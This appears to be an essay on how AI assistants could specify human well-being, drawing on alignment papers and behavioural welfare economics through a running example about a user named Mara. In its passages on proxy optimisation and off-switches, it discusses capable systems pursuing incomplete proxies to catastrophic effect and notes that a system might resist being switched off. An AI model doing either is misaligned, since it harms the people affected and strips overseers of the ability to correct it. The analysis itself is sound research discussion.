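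Katja Grace, who researches the risks of AI, has doubts about both properties. In the usual examples, a person writes a description of what is good and forgets something huge, such as consciousness. Grace compares this to describing a face and forgetting the nostrils. A system that learned from many examples would make different and probably smaller mistakes, just as image models trained on faces produce much better faces than anyone could by following a written description. She is also unsure that a small distance from human values would lose everything. The argument seems to assume that one AI system suddenly takes over the world and keeps its values forever. If AI gains influence gradually, the outcome depends on whether people can correct its errors faster than its influence grows. People already use laws and social pressure to restrain companies and political processes that don't fully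 share their values.

The comparison with faces is helpful, but it works best for typical faces. An image model can recognise almost every face in a photo album and still give its highest score to a strange pattern that no person would call a face. An optimiser looks for the highest score, so it is more likely than an ordinary user to find that pattern. Grace's point about gradual influence avoids this difficulty because it relies on people noticing when something is going wrong and being able to act, so the learned values don't have to be right in extreme cases.

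### Differences between people

Carlsmith points out in *An even deeper atheism* (2024) that if slight differences in values were ruinous, they should also be ruinous between one person and another. The best general argument he finds for the claim that value is fragile is a version of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Two sets of values may agree about the options people normally face but disagree about the much larger range that an extreme optimiser searches. The best option according to one set of values may then be no better than a random one according to the other.

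This argument applies to people as well as machines. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with a future in which people repeat the best possible experience or live in experience machines. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, these friends would destroy everything of value if they had enough power. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, agree about most ordinary questions with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would leave it empty. Taken to its limit, the argument implies that people can't even trust their own future selves, because reading a book might change their values slightly.

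One reply is that people's values would converge if they thought about them for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Still, he thinks many people, given the power to bring about their ideal futures, would do much better than a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. He also thinks the assumptions behind the fragility argument can be questioned in many ways.

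He also suggests that the problem is partly about the balance of power. People with different values live together fairly well, in part because nobody can reorganise the whole world around their own. This is only modest comfort, since AI could upset the balance, and a world divided among many AI systems would not be good for people if none of the systems cared about them.

Much the same is true of theories of well-being. A hedonist and a defender of an objective list would probably give Mara similar advice about sleep, friends and work. If they could redesign her life without limit, the hedonist might put her in an experience machine, while the other would refuse to. How exactly a developer must specify well-being therefore depends on how far the system can move people from their current lives.

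### What happens to the goods a proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this problem mathematically. A person cares about several features of the world and wants more of each, but limited resources eventually force trade-offs between them. An AI system keeps changing the world to increase a proxy that includes only some of these features.

Their first theorem states that if this process settles down, every feature the proxy leaves out ends at its lowest possible level. To see why, suppose Mara's assistant has a proxy that ignores friendship, and she still has some friendship left. The assistant could raise the proxy by shifting a little of the time she spends on friendship to rest, so the process hasn't settled down yet.

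Suppose Mara has 9 units of time to divide between rest, friendship and achievement, and her well-being equals the three amounts multiplied together. The assistant's proxy for her well-being multiplies only rest and achievement.

| How far the assistant pursues the proxy | Rest | Friendship | Achievement | Proxy | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| Mildly | 3.25 | 2.5 | 3.25 | 10.6 | 26.4 |
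| Strongly | 4 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Fully | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 20.3 | 0 |

Mara loses about 2 per cent of her well-being if a friend uses this flawed list to give her a little advice, but all of it if a powerful optimiser uses the same list. Giving up the first half unit of friendship lowers her well-being by only 0.6, because more rest and achievement almost make up for it, whereas giving up the last half unit lowers it by 9. The proxy rises the whole time, so the assistant cannot tell from it that anything is wrong.

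The flawed list could help Mara at first. If she begins with 2 units of rest, 5 of friendship and 2 of achievement, her well-being is 20. Pursuing the proxy raises it to 27 as friendship falls to 3. Pursuing the proxy further lowers her well-being, and once friendship drops below about 1.4, she would have been better off without the assistant.

These results depend on multiplying the three goods. If Mara's well-being were their sum, every division would give 9, and leaving out friendship would not make her worse off. So whether the omission matters depends on whether other goods can make up for a lack of friendship. Philosophers who defend objective lists also have to answer this question about well-being.

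Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives conditions under which optimising an incomplete proxy eventually pushes a person's utility below any given level. Roughly, any change to the world must become impossible or undesirable if taken far enough, and at least one feature the proxy omits must be able to fall far enough. Their example is a recommender system whose designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100, so the best total score is 20, with 5 for each. If no score can fall below zero, a system that maximises only revenue and engagement raises these two to about 7.1 each and reduces the other two to zero, for a total of about 14.1.

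In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that the condition that moving far enough in any direction must make the world impossible or undesirable is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because, even when it holds, a proxy can leave people better off if the omitted good can't fall very far. In one of his examples, happiness and beauty each start at 2, for a total of 4. A system that maximises happiness alone ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, a slight improvement. If both had started at 3, the same outcome would have been a loss. The condition is too strong because it excludes any case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get, and proxies can fail in those cases too.

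Neth proposes a simpler condition, Actual Balance. It requires that some good the proxy omits is above its minimum now, and that every possible situation with that good at its minimum is worse than the present one. If this holds, maximising the proxy eventually makes things worse than doing nothing. Mara's even split meets the condition, because she has some friendship and every division without friendship scores zero. Many real lives probably meet it too. But the result is about the long run and doesn't establish how soon the harm begins. NeurIPS (2020) accepted Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper, but reviewers questioned how well the model applies to current real-world settings.

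### Ways to make an incomplete goal safer

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. In the first, the system leaves the omitted goods as they are. If Mara's assistant had to keep friendship at 3, its best option would be to divide the other 6 units evenly. But it is hard to tell a system to protect things that nobody has listed.

The second remedy is to let the person revise the proxy or switch the system off at regular intervals. This offers no guarantee if the system can destroy one good for a tiny gain in another, because the safest choice is then to switch it off immediately. If the system wastes nothing, a proxy that includes the goods the person currently cares about most will improve things for a while, and the person can then choose a new one. This works only if the system changes the world slowly enough for people to react. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible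 outcome in the model, provided that the proxy at each stage contains the goods that matter most and least at the margin.

Neth objects that anyone who could measure every good and its importance at each stage would hardly need a proxy. He prefers the less ambitious rule of pursuing the best available proxy and stopping when things start to get worse. The rule requires people to know only whether life is improving, but even that can be difficult. Harm may take years to appear or have some other cause. A system might also resist being switched off. Still, Neth thinks building a system that accepts being switched off is probably easier than finding the best proxy for every situation.

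Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information, in bits, a system's goal must contain about what its designer really wants in order to be safe. For goals that score outcomes, they prove that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable system causes a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of this information. Training data count towards this amount, so learning values from examples does not avoid the problem. Language models learn from a vast quantity of text, but how much of it is relevant to what people value is a further question.

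In Marklund and colleagues' model, incompetence is fairly safe. A robot with an untrained neural network will fall over and lie there, whereas a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal may rearrange the world. Similarly, a coding agent that acted at random on an energy grid's software would struggle to get a single change accepted. An outcome counts as catastrophic in the model if it falls below a threshold between what an uninformed system would achieve and what a capable system with an arbitrary goal would. Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting a system's capabilities by the right amount gives valuable outcomes, much as Mara gains if her assistant stops at the even split.

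These results give precise support to Yudkowsky's claim, but only for systems that pursue a fixed goal about outcomes as far as they can. Marklund and colleagues contrast such goals with ones that evaluate a system's actions directly, as when a system learns to imitate people. A developer who avoids fixed goals about outcomes may therefore not need a complete account of human values. But much of the appeal of superintelligence is that it could find ways to do things people don't know how to do, such as curing cancer, and it is hard to reward a system for that without scoring outcomes.

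### The case for settling for less

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that AI systems should follow norms suited to their social roles. A system with a narrow job should meet the standards of that job, and a general-purpose assistant those of a good assistant. The people affected should negotiate these standards, which can differ between systems. The proposal replaces the search for one complete set of values with many smaller agreements.

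Human professions work similarly. A pharmacist has to warn customers about dangerous drug combinations but doesn't need a theory of the good life. Mara's assistant could likewise have duties to be honest about what her feed is doing, to keep her messages private and to leave alone anything she hasn't asked it to change, and it wouldn't need to know how much friendship is worth to fulfill them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also deny that a rational system has to maximise a single utility function. They think developers can build tool-like systems whose preferences are coherent only within a particular task. If they are right, the fragility argument does not apply to every advanced system, because it concerns systems that optimise one set of values as far as possible.

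The objection is that standards for a good assistant may themselves depend on an account of well-being. People expect a good assistant to use some judgement about their interests, especially when an instruction is vague or would hurt them. The best reply is that the assistant needs this judgement only for the cases its role covers, and can ask when it is unsure. That is plausible for an assistant that books appointments, but less so for one that Mara asks to help her live better.

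The philosophers Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius faced a similar problem in government policy. In *Well-Being Policy* (2015), they defended pragmatic subjectivism, the view that governments trying to promote well-being should promote what the people concerned see as good for them. That would be pleasure for a hedonist and excellence for a follower of Aristotle. They base this view on respect for persons, and it doesn't require any particular theory of well-being to be true. An objective list theorist could accept it as a rule for governments while believing that some citizens are wrong about their own good.

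This could let a developer leave the dispute about the nature of well-being to philosophers. But Haybron and Tiberius want policy to follow people's values and not their mere preferences, so somebody still has to tell the two apart. In Mara's case, her belief that reading makes her life better would count for more than an urge to pick up her phone. If she also values being absorbed in her phone, the principle doesn't determine which value should take priority. It also doesn't settle what to do for someone who, like Elster's fox, has learned to value only what is available. Governments can partly rely on elections and courts to correct their mistakes, but a personal assistant may act long before anyone else notices.

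A different way to manage without a full account is for a system to recognise that it is uncertain and let people decide. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others studied this in 2017 in a model called the off-switch game. Suppose Mara's assistant considers cancelling an evening with friends so that she can rest. It thinks there is an even chance that this would be worth 10 to her or would cost her 20. Cancelling has an expected value of -5, and doing nothing has a value of 0. Asking her is worth 5 if she always answers correctly. If she is wrong with probability e, asking is worth

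5(1 - e) - 10e = 5 - 15e

This is better than doing nothing as long as she is wrong less than a third of the time.

The advantage of asking shrinks as the assistant becomes more confident. If it is 95 per cent sure that cancelling would help, it will ask Mara only if it expects her to be wrong less than about one time in ten. That is reasonable if the confidence is justified. But an assistant whose list omits friendship may be confident because it has missed what she would lose. So deference protects her only if the assistant is uncertain about the right things, including goods that its designers didn't think of.

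### Whether avoiding harm is enough

In *Positive Alignment*, Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues, including researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argue that most alignment work aims too low. They compare it to twentieth-century psychology, in which researchers concentrated on mental illness and learned a great deal about treating it. But their measures for diagnosing illness could not show what a good life was. An AI system could likewise follow every safety rule and still flatter people or waste their time.

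Developers usually deal with such faults one at a time, sometimes only after they have caused harm. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest that a system aimed at human flourishing might avoid many of them from the start. If it aimed to support a user's long-term growth, for instance, it would have a reason not to flatter them. Their evidence is mainly an analogy with research in which positive psychology reduced psychiatric symptoms, which is enough to justify testing the idea but not yet to expect it to work.

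One account of flourishing includes physical and mental health, satisfaction with life, meaning, character and close relationships. Knowledge and beauty are not on this list, so the omitted-goods model suggests that a system that maximised everything on it might sacrifice both. A refusal to deceive people, by contrast, doesn't become dangerous just because a system is very good at following it. Defenders of modest standards can therefore say that a flawed goal gives a powerful system something harmful to pursue, while a flawed prohibition usually just fails to rule out some harmful actions.

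Laukkonen and colleagues warn against treating well-being as a single objective to maximise, and they want users and communities to choose what a system should promote. Some people might choose a system that simply follows instructions, and others might ask for one that holds them to their long-term goals. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish this kind of guidance from experts deciding how everyone should live. Their proposal comes close to pragmatic subjectivism, since people's own values would determine what the system promotes.

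They also have a good reply to anyone who wants assistants to stay out of the matter. More than a billion people use AI systems every month, and an assistant affects how they spend their time whether or not its designers have a view about well-being. If nobody considers whether Mara's evenings are going well, the assistant may end up optimizing for some other measure, such as how long she stays on her phone.

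Consent works best when people know what they are agreeing to. Mara can authorise an assistant to lock her phone at ten and decide after a month whether that was a good idea. If she authorises one to help her flourish, she leaves far more for its designers to interpret, so they will need a better account of what is good for her.

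## Economic experiments: separating mistakes from preferences

If Mara can authorise an assistant to lock her phone, her answer may depend on when it asks. She would probably agree in the morning and refuse at eleven at night. Economists have run many experiments on choices that shift with circumstances, and for more than twenty years they have argued about which of the conflicting choices to respect.

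### Choices that depend on the circumstances

Standard welfare economics relies on revealed preferences. This works only if people choose the same thing whenever the relevant facts are the same, but they often don't.

*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a well-known experiment from 1990. Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler offered one group of students a choice between a coffee mug and various amounts of money. They gave another group the mug and asked whether they would sell it back for each of those amounts. The two groups had the same options, since every student would go home with either a mug or the money. But the median value of the mug was $3.12 for choosers and $7.12 for sellers, so at a price of $5 a typical chooser would take the money while a typical seller would keep the mug.

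The usual explanation is that losses affect people more than gains do, but it is hard to see why this should make a mug worth twice as much. Still, the experiment doesn't show whether the sellers valued the mug too highly or the choosers valued it too little.

A field experiment from 1998 is closer to Mara's case. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen let workers choose a free snack, such as an apple or a Mars bar, for delivery a week later. Some workers chose after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when most people are hungrier. The researchers varied the delivery time separately. For any given delivery time, workers were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon. Their hunger when choosing didn't affect how hungry they would be a week later, but it probably helped them imagine enjoying the Mars bar.

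Some inconsistent choices are clearly mistakes. Several companies may sell a household the same electricity under different tariffs, and Infante and colleagues note that customers often fail to pick the cheapest when the tariffs are complicated. Almost everyone would rather pay less for the same thing, so an economist can identify the error by comparing prices. Economists have no similar way to check whether an apple is better than a Mars bar, or a novel better than a social media feed.

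### A criterion that never overrules choice

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, tried to keep the useful parts of the standard approach without guessing what people really want. They distinguish the options in a choice from its "ancillary conditions", such as the order of a menu, the default option or the time of the choice. These conditions may affect what someone chooses but don't matter for judging the result. By their criterion, a person unambiguously chooses x over y if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the ancillary conditions.

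Suppose Mara can scroll, read or stare at the wall, and that she chooses as follows:

| Available options | Her choice at night | Her choice in the morning |
|---|---|---|
| Scrolling or reading | Scrolling | Reading |
| Scrolling or the wall | Scrolling | Scrolling |
| Reading or the wall | Reading | Reading |
| All three | Scrolling | Reading |

She never chooses the wall when she could scroll or read, so the criterion ranks both above it. It can't rank scrolling against reading, because she sometimes chooses each when the other is available. An assistant that followed the criterion could give her either one in place of the wall, but it couldn't claim to make her better off by replacing scrolling with reading.

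Mara's choices would be consistent if scrolling chosen at night and scrolling chosen in the morning counted as different things. Bernheim and Rangel object that her choices would then be useless to anyone who had to decide for her. An assistant can only offer her scrolling chosen by an assistant, which would be a third thing that she has never chosen or rejected.

The criterion never ranks options in a circle. If it ranked x above y, y above z, and z above x, Mara couldn't choose any of them when all three were available, because each would be ruled out by another. But she has to choose one. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other criterion can rank more options without sometimes overruling a person's choice.

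The criterion is more useful when people are more consistent. If one student valued the mug at both $3.12 and $7.12, the criterion would rank the mug above any amount under $3.12 and below any amount over $7.12, but would not rank it against the amounts in between. If the two values were $5.00 and $5.10, the gap would hardly matter. Bernheim and Rangel prove more generally that their criterion approaches the standard one as inconsistencies shrink. Economists can therefore ignore small inconsistencies, but not Mara's, because she reverses her choice completely.

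When each set of choices is consistent on its own, as in Mara's case, the criterion in effect treats the two Maras as different people and counts a change as an improvement only if both would choose it. Carroll and colleagues' strictest test for AI systems uses much the same rule.

### Discarding suspect choices

We can get a ranking by ignoring some of the choices, but the ranking depends on which ones we ignore. If we discard the night column of the table as a series of lapses, the morning column ranks reading first, scrolling second and the wall last. We could just as well discard the morning column, and then scrolling comes first.

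Some say that the earlier choice is the better guide because Mara makes it before temptation can affect her. Others favour the later choice because they think people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them, and think about it too abstractly from a distance. Bernheim and Rangel write, "Choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy." Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems about behaviour and goals lead to the same conclusion.

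Asking Mara which of her choices should count doesn't help, because she has to answer at some particular time. If she answers in the morning, she is making another choice away from the temptation, and the dispute is about whether to trust those choices. Asking her to choose between her ways of choosing would raise the same question about that choice, and so on without end.

Bernheim and Rangel would discard a choice only if there were evidence that the person had misunderstood the options. They imagine someone who picks one option when hearing both described, and the other when part of the description is in writing. If the room was dark, the person may not have been able to read the written part, so it makes sense to trust the choice made after hearing both descriptions. Similarly, American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left. On this account, the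 visitors are wrong about their options, but there is nothing wrong with their preference for crossing safely.

Addiction is a harder case. In earlier work, Bernheim and Rangel argued from neuroscience that repeated drug use disrupts the part of the brain that predicts rewards, so that cues such as the sight of a drug make people expect too much from it. They proposed ignoring choices made in the presence of those cues. If the buzz of a notification had the same effect on Mara, an economist could discard her night choices for the same reason. That would require evidence that she expects more from the feed than she gets. If she predicts her evening accurately and scrolls anyway, she hasn't made this kind of mistake.

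### How much phone use is a mistake?

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tried to measure how much time people spend on their phones because of self-control problems. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram and had them install an app that recorded their phone use. The 1,933 people whose data they analysed initially spent an average of 153 minutes a day on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

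The experiment had two parts, and chance decided who took part in each:

- A quarter of participants could earn $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their use of these apps over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day. In the two three-week periods after the payments stopped, they still used the apps for 19 and then 12 minutes a day less than the others, which suggests that phone use is partly a habit.
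- About 60 per cent of participants could set daily limits for each app, which took effect the next day. Nobody paid them to do so, but 78 per cent were still using limits that would restrict them in the final weeks. Over 12 weeks, access to the limits reduced use by an average of 22 minutes a day.

The participants with limits were also willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. This makes sense if people expect to be tempted. It is odd in standard theory, because someone who wants to use their phone less can do so without a limit.

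To estimate the long-run effect of temptation, Allcott and colleagues used an economic model. They assumed that the limits removed temptation completely, so that the initial reduction of 24.3 minutes a day was its direct effect. They then added the effect of habit. In the model, an extra minute of daily use over three weeks leads to about 0.34 extra minutes a day in the next three weeks, 0.10 in the three after that, and so on, for a total of about 0.49. The long-run effect of temptation is therefore

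24.3 / (1 - 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

This is 31 per cent of the original 153 minutes.

The calculation also assumes that demand is linear and that habits fade at a constant rate. It predicted that the effect of the limits would grow as habits weakened, but the effect shrank slightly. But Allcott and colleagues tried many alternative assumptions, and most gave a larger estimate. The participants were not typical of American adults, and the experiment began early in the coronavirus pandemic. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) note that short videos have become much more popular since then. They also report that temptation added less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants, but more than 100 for 13 per cent.

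A different assumption matters more for Mara, which is that people's plans are right and their choices in the moment are mistaken. In the model, temptation is the difference between what people choose at the time and what they would have chosen in advance. People act in the moment as if an hour on these apps were worth $1.09 more to them than they thought beforehand, and the model treats that extra $1.09 as an illusion. But the same data could also be explained by the $1.09 being real and people failing to appreciate it in advance. People who set limits would then be depriving themselves of something valuable. The 48 minutes measures the gap between people's plans and their behaviour, but it doesn't show that the plans are right.

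The $4.20 can't justify that step, because people decided in advance how much the limits were worth to them. Keeping to the limits they set would have cut their use by 53 minutes a day, but in the moment they often postponed them. Most users could do this, some only after a wait of up to 20 minutes. Still, only about 4 per cent switched the feature off for good. About half of the time saved went to other apps on the phone, so if an assistant locked Mara's feed, she might play a game instead of reading.

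The surveys offer some independent support for the plans. Both the payments and the limits reduced signs of addiction, such as losing sleep because of the phone. The payments also raised an overall measure of how people felt about their lives by 0.09 standard deviations, a quarter to two-fifths of the typical effect of psychological treatments such as self-help or individual therapy. But this gain came mainly from better concentration, and the payments had no clear effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression.

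The harm from overuse may also be smaller than 48 minutes a day suggests. People who overuse an app a little lose very little, since the first extra minutes are worth almost as much to them as whatever else they would have done. Using the 24.3 minutes from the limits and the $1.09 an hour, Allcott and colleagues put the loss at about 22 cents a day:

1/2 × 24.3/60 hours × $1.09 ≈ $0.22

This leaves out any effect that builds up over time. After a year of using her phone less, Mara might feel calmer or miss the friends she used to talk to. Allcott and colleagues could not estimate such effects, and say this ruled out a full analysis of people's welfare.

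### The inner rational agent

Economists often go further than discarding a few choices and try to work out what someone would have chosen without errors of reasoning. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this "preference purification". Infante and colleagues object that it treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Economists don't literally believe this, but their method only works if removing people's errors would leave consistent preferences. Infante and colleagues see no general reason to expect this.

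They illustrate this with a man named Joe, who chooses between cake and fruit in a cafeteria and takes whichever is nearer the front of the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but also all the relevant information, the intelligence of Einstein and the self-control of Gandhi. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would bring and how much healthier the fruit would be, but he may still be unable to tell which matters more. If so, he has no reason to resist his inclination to take whatever is at the front. His choices would then depend on the display just as Joe's do, although he has made no error.

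Infante and colleagues include Bernheim and Rangel in their criticism because those two also discard choices made when someone's reasoning was impaired. The criticism seems less damaging to Bernheim and Rangel, because their criterion doesn't assume that the remaining choices will agree. If those choices conflict, the criterion leaves the options unranked.

Hausman replied that economists can sometimes identify a purified preference without imagining an inner agent. Suppose Joe cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thinks this is enough to show that health matters more to Joe than sweets, and that he would therefore choose the fruit if he were thinking clearly.

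Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) reply in *'On the Econ within'* by adding details to the story. Joe also thinks that small pleasures matter and that life has a place for spontaneity. When he notices his waistline in the mirror, he regrets the cake. But if he got to the cafeteria with too little money for cake, he would regret having to eat the fruit. We could ask him which of these moods reflects his true self, but his answer would probably depend on his mood at the time.

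In the morning Mara, too, may regret having scrolled, and at night she may regret having agreed to the lock. This is a good reason not to treat regret as decisive, but it doesn't make all regrets equal. If Mara regretted the lock for five minutes and the scrolling for most of the next day, many people would think this favoured the lock. They would be relying on a view about what makes a regret important, which is the kind of assumption that Infante and colleagues want economists to defend openly.

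### Later defences

Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, argues that these theories do not have to assume an inner rational agent. They require preferences to be reasonably well informed and consistent, and an economist can check whether they are without knowing what mental process produced them. This standard is much less demanding than requiring the preferences of a perfect reasoner or of the ideal advisers that philosophers have imagined.

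Fumagalli also thinks critics exaggerate how often people's preferences are too confused to reconstruct. People who choose x over y, y over z, and z over x are often willing to change one of these choices when someone points out the inconsistency. Economists can also use evidence other than choices, such as eye-tracking data that show whether someone looked at all the options. When people's valuations vary with the wording of the question, economists can at least give a range of values, as with the mug.

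This defence of the theory is convincing in ordinary cases, because it shows that economists can correct a false belief or a muddled ranking without first describing a perfectly rational version of the person. It helps less with Mara, because her morning and night choices are each consistent and may both be well informed. Fumagalli accepts that reconstructing preferences usually depends on assumptions about what welfare is, but he attributes this to the concept of welfare rather than to a flaw in these theories. If he is right, observing more choices will not remove the need for such assumptions.

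Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, argues that preference purification is futile. The argument starts from the point that economists model people as if they had precise attitudes, when their attitudes are often fuzzy. If Mara's attitude to reading is fuzzy, the exact value an economist assigns to it may come from the model rather than from her.

### Valuing opportunity instead

Robert Sugden has argued since 2004 that economists should give up trying to satisfy people's "true" preferences. He proposes that economists instead value people's opportunities to get what they want, whatever that is and however often it changes. This approach doesn't assume that people choose well. Both the book and the phone would stay within Mara's reach, and neither choice would count as a mistake.

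This is attractive as a rule for governments and markets, since they know little about any one person. It would also let an AI developer avoid saying what is good for Mara, but that makes it an alternative to a theory of well-being. It also has difficulty with people who want fewer opportunities, such as the participants who paid to keep their limits because they wanted to prevent themselves from doing something later. If an assistant offers Mara a lock, it adds an option in the morning and removes one at night, and somebody has to decide which counts for more. A lock that opens after a delay is a reasonable compromise, but the length of the delay determines how much control Mara has in the morning over what she can do at night.

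*The view from manywhere* suggests focusing on a person's ability to confront the different judgements they make about their welfare, rather than on what that welfare consists in. An assistant could remind Mara at night of what she said that morning, and in the morning of how much she had enjoyed the feed. She might come to a settled view, or learn that she doesn't have one. The assistant would still influence her by choosing when to remind her and what to say, but it wouldn't have to decide in advance which of her judgements was right.

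### Correcting human feedback

The dispute about purified preferences also applies to reinforcement learning from human feedback, because people's judgements about which answer is better may depend on seemingly irrelevant things. Vincent Conitzer and co-authors argued in 2024 that social choice theory should guide the use of such feedback, and asked whether correcting the feedback for bias would recover anything real.

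Some corrections are easy to defend. If a rater tends to prefer whichever answer comes first, a developer can show each pair in both orders and average the results, since nobody thinks coming first makes an answer better. If the rater's choice changes with the order, Bernheim and Rangel's criterion would leave the two answers unranked, which may also be useful to know.

Other corrections are closer to the case of Joe's cake. Suppose raters prefer answers with a warm tone. Some may wrongly think that warm answers are more accurate, which a developer could discover by checking the facts. Others may simply like warmth. Adjusting every rating to remove the effect of tone would correct the first group's mistake but override the second group's preference.

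Economists have tried a similar adjustment in medicine. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker considered in 2001 how a doctor should treat an unconscious patient who had earlier answered survey questions about risky treatments. Infante and colleagues describe their proposal:

1. Use the answers to estimate how much extra weight the patient gives to losses and how far they misjudge probabilities.
2. Remove both effects from the model.
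3. Choose the treatment that the corrected model recommends.

Suppose an operation is equally likely to give a patient 10 more healthy years or take away 6, and the patient's answers imply that losses count double. With that weighting, the operation scores 0.5 × 10 - 0.5 × 2 × 6 = -1, and the doctor should not operate. Without it, the operation scores 0.5 × 10 - 0.5 × 6 = 2, and the doctor should operate.

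Whether this recovers what the patient really wanted depends on why they gave losses more weight. They may have misread the question, or care more about keeping the years they expect to have than about gaining extra ones. The proposal assumes that expected utility theory, the standard theory of decision, is the right guide. Even Leonard Savage, one of the theory's founders, at first made choices that violated it. He decided those choices were mistaken but admitted that they still appealed to him. Hausman, who defends some forms of purification, rejected this one as question-begging.

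So correcting feedback can recover people's real preferences when the error can be identified separately, such as when a rater got a fact wrong. When the only sign of an error is that people's answers don't fit a model, the corrected answers may express preferences that nobody has ever had. A developer might still have good reasons of their own to use them, for example because a system trained on consistent answers is easier to predict.

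AI researchers have borrowed a lot from economists' models of choice. Economists have long used a standard formula for noisy choices to study demand, and AI researchers usually use the same formula to turn people's comparisons of answers into a reward function. In 2016 Owain Evans and co-authors showed how to infer the preferences of people who overvalue immediate rewards, if the model describes this bias correctly. In 2024 Kawin Ethayarajh and co-authors trained language models with an objective based on Kahneman and Amos Tversky's theory of how people weigh gains and losses. They built the asymmetry between gains and losses into the training and did not try to correct for it.

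Economists' methods for deciding which choices to trust have had less influence. Few AI developers ask whether a preference holds in every relevant condition, or measure what users would pay to restrict their own later use. Both would be practical. A company could let a random half of its users limit their use of an assistant in advance, as Allcott and colleagues did with phone apps, and see how many kept the limits. It could then identify users whose behaviour differed from their plans and ask them what they wanted the assistant to do about it.

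## Surveys and interviews: asking people what is good for them

Even perfectly consistent choices can fail to reveal what is good for a person. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bernheim, 2008) gives the example of someone who has to divide a cash prize with a partner and splits it equally because he would feel guilty about taking it all. He might be better off if somebody else gave him the whole prize, because he would have the money without the guilt. None of his choices can reveal this, because if we let him choose whether someone else should impose the unequal split, he is still responsible for the result and may refuse out of guilt.

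But if someone else gives him the whole prize, we can ask him how he feels about it. An assistant could likewise ask Mara how she felt on an evening when her phone was broken. So asking provides evidence that choices can't, as long as people's answers mean roughly what they seem to mean. Bernheim himself thinks attempts to measure well-being directly face serious conceptual difficulties.

### Satisfaction, feelings and flourishing

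Researchers use the term "subjective well-being" for the ways people experience and judge their own lives. The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), a set of guidelines for national statistics offices, divides it into life evaluation, affect and eudaimonia.

Life evaluation is a person's considered judgement of their life. Surveys usually ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, often on a scale from 0 to 10. By 2023, almost 90 per cent of OECD countries included such a question in their household surveys. Respondents choose their own standard of judgement. Mara might answer 7 because her life compares well with her sister's, or because it falls a little short of what she hoped for at twenty.

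Affect means feelings at or near a particular time. People remember these best over short periods, so researchers ask about the present moment or the day before. Mara could report that she felt cheerful at half past ten last night and tired at eight this morning. We can learn little about her life from one ordinary day, and a survey about "yesterday" needs many respondents for unusual days to average out. Partly for this reason, the OECD (2025) removed three questions about yesterday's feelings from its short list of recommended questions and added one about physical and emotional pain over the past week.

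Eudaimonia is roughly the sense that one is living well, for example that one's activities are worthwhile and that one is competent, independent and still developing. A single question can only summarise this, so psychologists often ask several. One widely used scale, developed by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, has two questions on each of five areas: happiness and satisfaction, health, meaning, character, and close relationships. Suppose Mara scores 8 in four areas and 3 in relationships, while her friend scores 7 in all five. Both average 7, but concluding that they are doing equally well assumes that Mara's higher scores in the other areas fully make up for her low score in relationships.

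These measures correspond loosely to different theories of well-being. Questions about feelings fit hedonism, and flourishing scales resemble objective lists. But even a flourishing scale records how things seem to the person answering it. Someone can feel that their work is worthwhile when it isn't, just as someone in an experience machine would report an excellent life. The OECD treats subjective well-being as only one part of well-being, alongside others such as income, health and safety.

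### Whether people choose what they expect to make them happier

Economists who use these answers in place of choices often assume that people choose whatever they think will give them the most subjective well-being. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) tested this assumption in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* One of their 13 scenarios offers two jobs. The first pays $80,000 a year and leaves time for about seven and a half hours of sleep a night, while the second pays $140,000 but leaves time for only six. In most versions of the survey, respondents said which job they thought they would choose and which they thought would make them happier or more satisfied.

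The respondents were 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a representative sample of 1,000 American adults, and 633 students at Cornell University. On average, the two answers agreed 83 per cent of the time. Most disagreements were in the same direction, as the table shows. The figures for students leave out those who expected no difference in happiness.

| Respondents | First option or second | Happier with the first, would choose the second | Happier with the second, would choose the first |
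|---|---|---|---|
| Denver patients | Sleep or income | 12% | 1% |
| American adults | Sleep or income | 7% | 1% |
| Cornell students | Sleep or income | 23% | 1% |
| Cornell students | Following an interest or a practical career | 35% | 3% |
| Cornell students | An apple or an orange | 3% | 2% |

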